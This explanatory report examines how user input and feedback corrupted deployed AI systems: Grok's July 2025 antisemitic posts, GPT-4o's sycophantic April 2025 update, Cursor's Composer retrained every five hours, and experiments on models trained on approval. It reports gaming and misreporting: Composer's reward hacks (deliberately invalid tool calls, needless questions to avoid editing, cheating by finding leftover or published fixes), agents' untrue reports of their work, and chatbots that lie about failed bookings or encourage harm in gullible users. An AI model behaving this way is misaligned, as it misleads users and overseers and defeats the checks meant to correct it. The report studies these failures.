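xAI could repair the fault that it described by taking out some code. It didn't need to retrain anything, and the thread that had set Grok off on Tuesday would have no hold on it in a different thread on Wednesday. Behaviour that a model has learned persists wherever people use it. The company has to restore a checkpoint from before the lesson, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, or train again. The "garbage" that Musk complained of is of this kind. Restoring the code of early July would not have touched it, and he promised a better foundation model instead.

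Waiting for learned behavior to fade is a poor remedy. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot became racist a day or two after he activated it. He used the logs to trace this to one vitriolic user. He let the bot keep learning from other people, and after a few months it made racist remarks much less often but had not stopped. This is one person's recollection of a small project, but it describes learned abuse more clearly than anything published about Tay.

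Bad input can also return if the company removes its own copy but others remain. Soon after the July posts, people asked Grok 4 for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". Grok's posts had become news and jokes, and the jokes had become search results, which created a feedback loop without any training. xAI again changed the prompt. Under the new wording, printed in The Decoder (2025), Grok is supposed to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. The company could make this change quickly, but the meme is still online, and another question could lead Grok to it.

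xAI also cannot shut off the feed permanently, because a bot that answers posts on X has to read them. The mushroom app, by contrast, would still work if its maker removed a foraging website from the list of permitted sites. xAI can decide how much weight Grok gives to posts, and the failure was in that setting.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

A laboratory test measures how a model responds to inputs the testers chose. Like a spot check of NELL's beliefs, it can easily miss rare faults. If one reply in 10,000 is vile, a test with 1,000 prompts will find nothing about 90% of the time. A bot that posts as fast as Tay would publish a vile reply about every hour and forty minutes. The rate also changes once the public is involved. On 4chan, one user's discovery became instructions for everybody in five minutes, and the rate then depended on how many people used them.

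Someone who tested Grok through the private chat on 8 July might well have passed it while the public account was praising Hitler. A useful test therefore has to run on the complete system, including the instructions, the search function and the surrounding code, with hostile threads as input. The company also has to repeat the test whenever any of these parts changes, even if the programmers think the change is unrelated to the model.

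xAI had already met this problem. In May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review, and began to publish it. Less than two months later, old instructions came back through a code update. Reviewing the prompt gives little protection if other code can add instructions to it.

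A test of the whole system covers only the threads that testers thought of, so the company also needs to check each reply before it appears. Messing said that he would have used a separate model to look for hate speech, and xAI announced such a block only after the damage was done. Filters can also miss things. Microsoft had evidently foreseen questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, because Tay gave almost identical prepared answers about it, but the company had not applied the same care to text that Tay repeated on request.

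### Regulators and courts

By early December 2026, no regulator or court had published a finding on what caused Grok's posts of July 2025. Poland said at the time that it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's remarks about politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content for the same reason. In November 2025, French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's statements denying the Holocaust, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By May 2026, the prosecutors were seeking charges against Musk and X that included complicity in denying crimes against humanity (Newsday, 2026). X has called the investigation politically motivated.

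German courts have held companies responsible for false statements by their AI systems. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI to spread a false claim about the campaign group Campact through the @grok account (Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*). In May 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction holding Google directly responsible for defamatory statements in the AI summaries above its search results (PPC Land, 2026). Under rulings like these, a company is responsible for what its system publishes even if it lets the system draw on public text.

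In September 2025 the European Commission asked X about Grok, including the antisemitic posts, and in January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The investigation mainly concerns sexualised images that Grok made of real people, but Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that a Commission spokesman also mentioned antisemitic content when explaining the decision. One question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions within its service before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X therefore has a duty to examine the bot together with its feed, and testing the model alone would not meet it. The investigation was still open when Vergnolle (2026) reported, in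 *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk.

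## User ratings as a training signal: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary users can spoil a chatbot without meaning any harm, unlike the people who baited Tay and Grok into misbehaving. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their own interests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

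About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is longer and describes the training and each check before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times and report some of what the company left out.

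### How several rewards become one

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in rounds rather than online. It released five major updates in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, a much slower pace than Cursor's five-hour cycle. In each round, the company starts from a base model and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Such a score is called a reward signal.

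OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules, and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

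The company did not publish the weights, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a user wants to put her savings into the cereal café. A candid answer warns her that few people will pay for soggy cereal, and a flattering one calls the plan bold. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. A second new signal, which measures how well an answer fits what the system remembers about her, gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The total reward is a weighted average of the three scores.

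| Illustrative weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 75% primary, 25% thumbs | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 75% primary, 25% personal fit | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| 50% primary, 25% thumbs, 25% personal fit | 0.625 | 0.675 |

Either new signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so a team that tested them separately would approve both. Together they reverse the ranking, because the primary signal still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher but now supplies only half of the total. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually and that the combination may have tipped the scales. However, OpenAI's other changes involved memory and fresher data, and it did not say that they worked as reward signals. In this example, the thumbs signal could also reverse the ranking alone if its weight exceeded 37.5%.

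A lead of 0.05 looks too small to matter, but training magnifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this kind of training, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β stands for how hard the training pushes. If the model used to give the two answers equally often, a β of 20 raises the flattering one to 73% and a β of 60 raises it to 95%. With the primary signal alone, a β of 20 would have made the candid answer almost certain.

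Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a model more sycophantic when, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with a user's false belief tend to earn higher rewards. They trace this pattern to the people who rate the answers. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, there is little agreement to amplify. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common. The researchers did not have GPT-4o's reward signals, so their work explains how OpenAI's account could be true but does not confirm it.

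Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings tend to favour flattery because users rate an answer when they read it, before they can see how its advice turns out. A user may approve of encouragement to open a café that fails a year later. OpenAI still finds the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They are probably good at catching code that doesn't run but bad at catching poor advice that pleases the user. Training on ratings can also lead to worse behaviour than flattery, as models trained on simulated ratings have learned to manipulate the users who rate them.

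### What the checks found

OpenAI ran offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before users see it. The tests covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

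The safety tests could block a release. They focused on malicious users who ask for something dangerous, but also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The update evidently passed, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that only the versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety were tried with users. Tests built around malicious users are unlikely to detect a model telling a well-meaning person that her bad idea is brilliant.

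Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said that it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests, and some testers worried more about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too eager to validate users, and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but then OpenAI had a clearer warning than its report suggests.

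The last step was an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. They preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between acting on good metrics and acting on a few experts' unease, and it released the update. Willison considers this the biggest mistake. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success inside the company. The experts' judgment that something was "slightly off" was hard to weigh against a percentage, but a sycophancy test would have expressed their concern as a number too.

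The A/B test could not have exposed the fault. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the test then counted thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether approval was the right thing to train for, however many users took part. The agreement between NELL's components about "persistent cookies" was weak evidence for much the same reason.

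Flattery brings users back as well as earning thumbs-up ratings, so return visits are less objective than they look. In late 2024 OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. Either way, a company can't treat heavier use as proof that its product is doing people good. For an A/B test to work as a safety check, someone also has to grade the chatbot's answers.

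### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. The company watched their feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder, free users got the earlier version first and paying users got it later on 29 April.

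OpenAI changed the prompt quickly, but it fixed the model by rolling back the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later stated that prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

But the restored version was also too flattering. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The maker of the mushroom app would face the same choice over its February checkpoint. OpenAI also had no established sycophancy test that it could run on its old versions to find out how far back the problem went.

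### Which reforms followed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, consider an opt-in early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first report, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose among personalities.

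The sycophancy tests came with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests for sycophancy, which was a better use of those tests than counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

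OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, and it does not say whether the same grader produced the test score. If so, the test has some of the weakness of the April A/B test, since a model could learn to score well with that grader without becoming less sycophantic. The scores at least did not come from the users being flattered.

A model with a low sycophancy score could still have other safety problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions or mania. Tested retrospectively, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases, compared with 97.6% and 92.6% for the October version. OpenAI had deliberately chosen cases that its models handled badly,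 so these are not rates for ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had released the August model with a much better sycophancy score but a serious weakness that the company had no test for at the time.

Later tests are more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who hold long conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and who respond to what the model says. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent real conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model write the last answer and checked the results. OpenAI calls this method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Nearly 200 early-access partners also tried GPT-5.5 before release. This partly fulfils the promise of an early trial, though partners are a more select group than users who volunteer.

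Sycophancy has become less visible in OpenAI's reporting. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, has sections on emotional reliance and mental health but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally. OpenAI did keep its promise about openness in this card, which reports where the new version did worse.

One of those results bears on the promise to block bad releases. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the update anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, it gave reassuring user data more weight than a warning from another test. This time the user data measured bad answers rather than likes, which makes the decision easier to defend. But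 self-harm comes up rarely, so a trial could easily miss a small increase. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newer model GPT-6 Astra had undergone an alignment evaluation that could have blocked even internal use. That is stricter than anything in the 2025 process, but it does not show that OpenAI would block a model for being sycophantic.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to verify, and some evidence suggests that OpenAI has not kept it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. User approval also remained a training signal for GPT-5's router, the program that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preferences and their switches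 between models. Customers did get the choice of personalities, including "candid" and "friendly".

### What the lawsuits allege

The lawsuits over GPT-4o are mostly about the model in general rather than the April update, which was live for less than a week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* counted at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. Complaints from November 2025 allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event in May 2024. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that the model had features intended to create psychological dependency.

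Several plaintiffs describe events after the rollback. Sam Nelson's family alleges that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT suggested he take Xanax for nausea from kratom, a herbal drug, without telling him the combination could kill him. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes OpenAI's reply that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter mentioned suicidal thoughts about 41 times before her death in July 2025 and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) covers a suit by Bowen Wan's parents, who allege that GPT-4o encouraged their daughter to stop her epilepsy medication and hide this from her doctors. Wan died in February 2026, the day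 before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

These are allegations, and they do not separate the effect of user ratings from other influences on GPT-4o. If the plaintiffs prove the later events, though, the rollback removed the version that embarrassed OpenAI but left a dangerous one in use. Outsiders would struggle to test this because, as Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o open to developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI had offered developers the later version used in ChatGPT under a name that did not identify a fixed copy, but withdrew it in February 2026.

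### Users who wanted the model back

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days because users protested. It announced a second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day by then, and developers could still use it in their own products.

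The protesters objected for several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% said the user depended on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Many users also resented losing the choice of model. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Both researchers searched for the protest's hashtag, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so the figures describe committed protesters rather than users in general.

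Some of these complaints are reasonable. People who have built a business around a tool need notice before it disappears. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and two weeks' notice the second time.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is harder to deal with. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users went beyond campaigning to keep the model and began building their own versions before it disappeared. OpenAI has no control over how those versions behave.

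From September 2025, while GPT-4o was still available, ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This let OpenAI limit the risk without withdrawing GPT-4o, but many protesters saw it as another way of taking their choice away. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

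## A coding model retrained every five hours: Cursor's Composer

Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, but can release a new version as often as every five hours. Given a bug report, Composer searches the project, reads files, runs commands and edits the code. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports. Cursor's code editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor described its training method in March, before the sale, and calls it real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

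### The five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how Cursor retrains the model. Cursor releases a checkpoint and records how users respond to it. It collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from these sessions and converts them into reward signals. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's work, but he would not describe the reward in more detail. Cursor then uses the reward signals to adjust all the model's weights, which produces the next checkpoint. It runs regression tests on this checkpoint and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours and then repeats.

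The main regression test is CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code and comes with a short, vague description, as real requests do. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it leaves the code alone when someone has only asked a question. Cursor does not say which of these tests it runs on every checkpoint. None of the tests it describes specifically measures how often Composer's code contains security holes.

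Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated projects. Cursor can copy a programmer's computer almost exactly but can't copy the programmer, a problem that training on real sessions solves. In a simulation, though, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts. With a real user it gets only one attempt, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a great deal of data. Real-time RL also can't create a model from scratch, because people would stop using a bad model and so stop providing feedback.

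Cursor reports A/B tests in which this training improved Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Differences this small can be reliable with enough users, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two figures also measure the kind of user reaction the model was trained to produce, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did. Kept edits are still better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to go on working with the code.

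### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor developed the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the tab key. Tab was already handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained its training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

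0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

To raise the reward, training estimates how a small change in the weights would affect it. The formula is

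∇J = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, R is the reward it received, and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights. In effect, training makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward.

The average has to cover actions chosen by the version being trained. Suppose the old version offered one kind of suggestion in half of all cases and the new version offers it in a tenth. That kind is then five times too common in the old records, so they misrepresent the effect of the next adjustment. They also contain nothing about habits the new version has just acquired. Training on the old records raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

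Cursor releases each new version and collects fresh data from it. For Tab, one step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Every step ends in a separate checkpoint, so this is very fast retraining rather than online learning, although the company calls it online RL.

Cursor could test each checkpoint for longer and still train on fresh data. If training paused while a checkpoint was tested for a week, the data that users later produced with it would be just as fresh. But the model would learn more slowly, and expensive processors would sit idle or do other work. Cassano expects the interval between updates to lengthen eventually anyway, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users need more time to judge the results.

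### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and Trapani's team disclosed two cases of reward hacking. In both, Composer avoided a bad score without doing better work.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer was never penalised for making one on a difficult task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A real attempt with probability p of success scores 2p − 1 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. When p is below one half, training favours the invalid call, and Composer did begin to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the example they now score −1, so a real attempt is never worse. Cursor does not say how it discovered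 the problem.

In the other hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. This was subtler because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead. The reward didn't penalise further questions either, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

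Tab's reward deliberately gives a zero for showing nothing, whereas the similar zeros in Composer's reward were accidental. Cursor fixed both of Composer's faults by changing the training rules. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would have achieved little on its own, because training would have resumed under the same reward.

### How much users can expose

Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because a model can exploit a flaw at any step from recording a click to computing the final score. But it argues that real users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to finish their work complain, and each attempted hack becomes a bug report.

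This has some merit, since a programmer whose code doesn't run will find out within minutes. Cassano also says that models can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one and use tricks in the simulation that they don't use elsewhere. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

The two hacks support Cursor's argument less than the company suggests. Users could see that a task had failed after a broken tool call, but Cursor was discarding those examples. In the other case, Cursor credits its own monitoring, rather than complaints, with catching the problem, and each question may well have seemed reasonable to the user who received it. Cursor adds that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

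Cursor can also catch cheating on simulated tasks without help from users. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the missing code. Cursor caught this with AI monitoring agents. Later, Cursor audited how models solved a public benchmark of software bugs and found that they often looked up the published fix. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Users would have been poor judges of this cheating, because someone with a real bug is glad when the model finds an existing fix.

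Hidden flaws are the most serious gap in Cursor's argument. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose a programmer asks it to add a search box to a shop's website, and it writes code that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The search box works, so the programmer keeps the edit and training rewards it. But an attacker can type a command in place of a search term and copy the customer records. If this happens six months later, Cursor may have released some 875 newer versions, and nothing in the training links the theft to the reward. If insecure code is also quicker to write, training will tend to favour it. This is an argument about incentives, and Cursor's posts on Composer contain no measurements of whether it has happened.

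Users who rely on an agent's summary of its work can also miss visible failures, and may be satisfied with work the agent never did. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), includes a test that compares an agent's report of its work with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true in 84% of cases, and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 59%.

Longer tasks should help somewhat. Jackson and Trapani's team expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. Users would notice more of the mistakes that appear only when the whole program runs, though the search box would still look fine to them.

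### Testing 1,750 releases a year

If users can't see a failure, the company has to find it by testing. Cursor says it releases new versions "as often as" every five hours, or at most 1,752 times a year (24 × 365 ÷ 5). It also says it holds back checkpoints that fail its tests, which would lower the total.

Suppose the company wants to show that each new version creates a serious security hole less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the probability of n clean trials in a row would be (1 − 1/10,000)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, this probability must be no more than 5%:

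(0.9999)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials without a failure for each release. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers ask for, that the trials are independent, that the grader detects every failure, and that the version stays fixed. Testing 30,000 rewordings of the same 300 tasks would provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. The number of trials required also rises if the grader is imperfect or the plan allows for a failure.

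| Test plan | Trials per release | Trials per year at 1,752 releases |
|---|---|---|
| No failures allowed, grader catches all of them | 30,000 | 52 million |
| One failure allowed, grader catches all of them | 47,400 | 83 million |
| No failures allowed, grader misses half of them | 59,900 | 105 million |

Cursor could probably run this many trials. At ten minutes each, 30,000 trials would take one hour on 5,000 machines. The technical report describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, though running the model in all of them would be expensive. Judging the results is harder. A person spending two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours per release, so a program has to do the grading, and it can miss the same kind of hole every time.

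Chance also matters when a company repeats a test this often. If every version had a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, about 88 versions a year would still pass by luck. If every version were ten times safer, about a quarter would still produce at least one failure, and Cursor would have to investigate about 450 false alarms a year. One in 10,000 is also not a demanding standard, since it would allow 40,000 failures a day at Tab's volume of 400 million daily requests.

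To rely on safety evidence from earlier versions, Cursor would have to compare each new checkpoint with a fully tested one, and not just with the one from five hours earlier. A new checkpoint will often differ little from the last, and most of the evidence will then still apply. But Cassano says that real-time RL takes very large steps, and even small changes can add up, as the fall in edits did.

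Updating the model less often for most users would reduce the testing load. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a reproduction of the Tab method, suggests starting with users who opt in to experimental models. Cursor could give volunteers a new checkpoint every five hours and everyone else a thoroughly tested one every week. The volunteers would supply fresh data, and 52 full tests a year would need about 1.6 million trials. However, a smaller group produces less feedback, and volunteers may not behave like other customers.

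### What Cursor and others have disclosed since

Cursor has published more about Composer's skill than about its safety. According to the technical report, Cursor watches for odd behaviour during training and sometimes adds rewards to correct it. The model had begun, for example, to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor's post of 18 May 2026 on Composer 2.5 discusses cheating openly but reports no tests of security or of harmful requests. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor left this out of its original announcement of Composer 2, which a co-founder later called "a miss". Customers therefore didn't know at first who had trained the underlying model.

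The models Cursor has since built with SpaceXAI come with more documentation, though the first model's documentation came late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. According to Forkast, it launched without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests. The card followed six days later. It covers skill at hacking, help with weapons, self-harm and sycophancy, but not how often the code Grok writes for customers has security holes. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a cybersecurity test called SecureCodeReview, but a model that is good at finding holes in other people's code can still leave them in its own.

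SpaceXAI trained both models partly on anonymised data from Cursor's users, so users' work still shapes the product through ordinary releases. The Grok 4.5 card states that most of its results come from the final deployed checkpoint, and it mentions no retraining after release. If the company retrained such a model on Composer's schedule, the card would be out of date after five hours.

Other companies have reason to copy the method. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies part of Cursor's training infrastructure, recommends that any company with a real product train its model against that product. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 already learned continuously from users' choices, although it only decided which model would answer. RLinf's reproduction shows that a small team can build the training system, but not how real users would affect the model, because the team had too few users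 and had another AI model score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9, above that of a model about twenty times its size. An AI judge also scored the final test, so part of the gain may reflect how the judge scores rather than what a programmer would keep.

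## Experiments on models trained from user feedback

OpenAI and Cursor keep most of their reward signals and user data private, so outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o or Composer without the user feedback to see what difference it made. Researchers can test the effect of feedback on smaller models by choosing the feedback, training a model on it and comparing the result with the original. So far the results conflict. In some experiments, models lied to users or repeated falsehoods that an attacker had planted, while in others feedback improved the model, at least for a while.

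### Harm aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots purely on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the year before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with each new version until approval stopped rising.

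The experiments used four settings. In the first, people with problems such as gambling or drug use talked to a therapy chatbot and rated it well if it encouraged the behavior. In the second, people asked a chatbot to book flights or tickets, but the booking tool always returned an error that they could not see. In the third, people asked whether to try something risky, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. In the fourth, people asked political questions and liked the chatbot to agree with them.

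Within a few rounds, the chatbots were encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the dangers of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with mixed groups of users. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habits. The chatbot had notes about each user, and the notes for this 2% described them as gullible or dependent on it. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users' habits and gave the other 98% proper advice.

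A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a harmful reply gains g in reward from a user who likes it and loses l with anyone else. If p is the probability that a particular user likes it, the harmful reply pays when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

If g and l are equal, p has to exceed one half. When the chatbot has no information about the user, p is 2% and good advice gets more reward. Once the notes identify the 2%, p is close to one for them and close to zero for everyone else, so the chatbot gets the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

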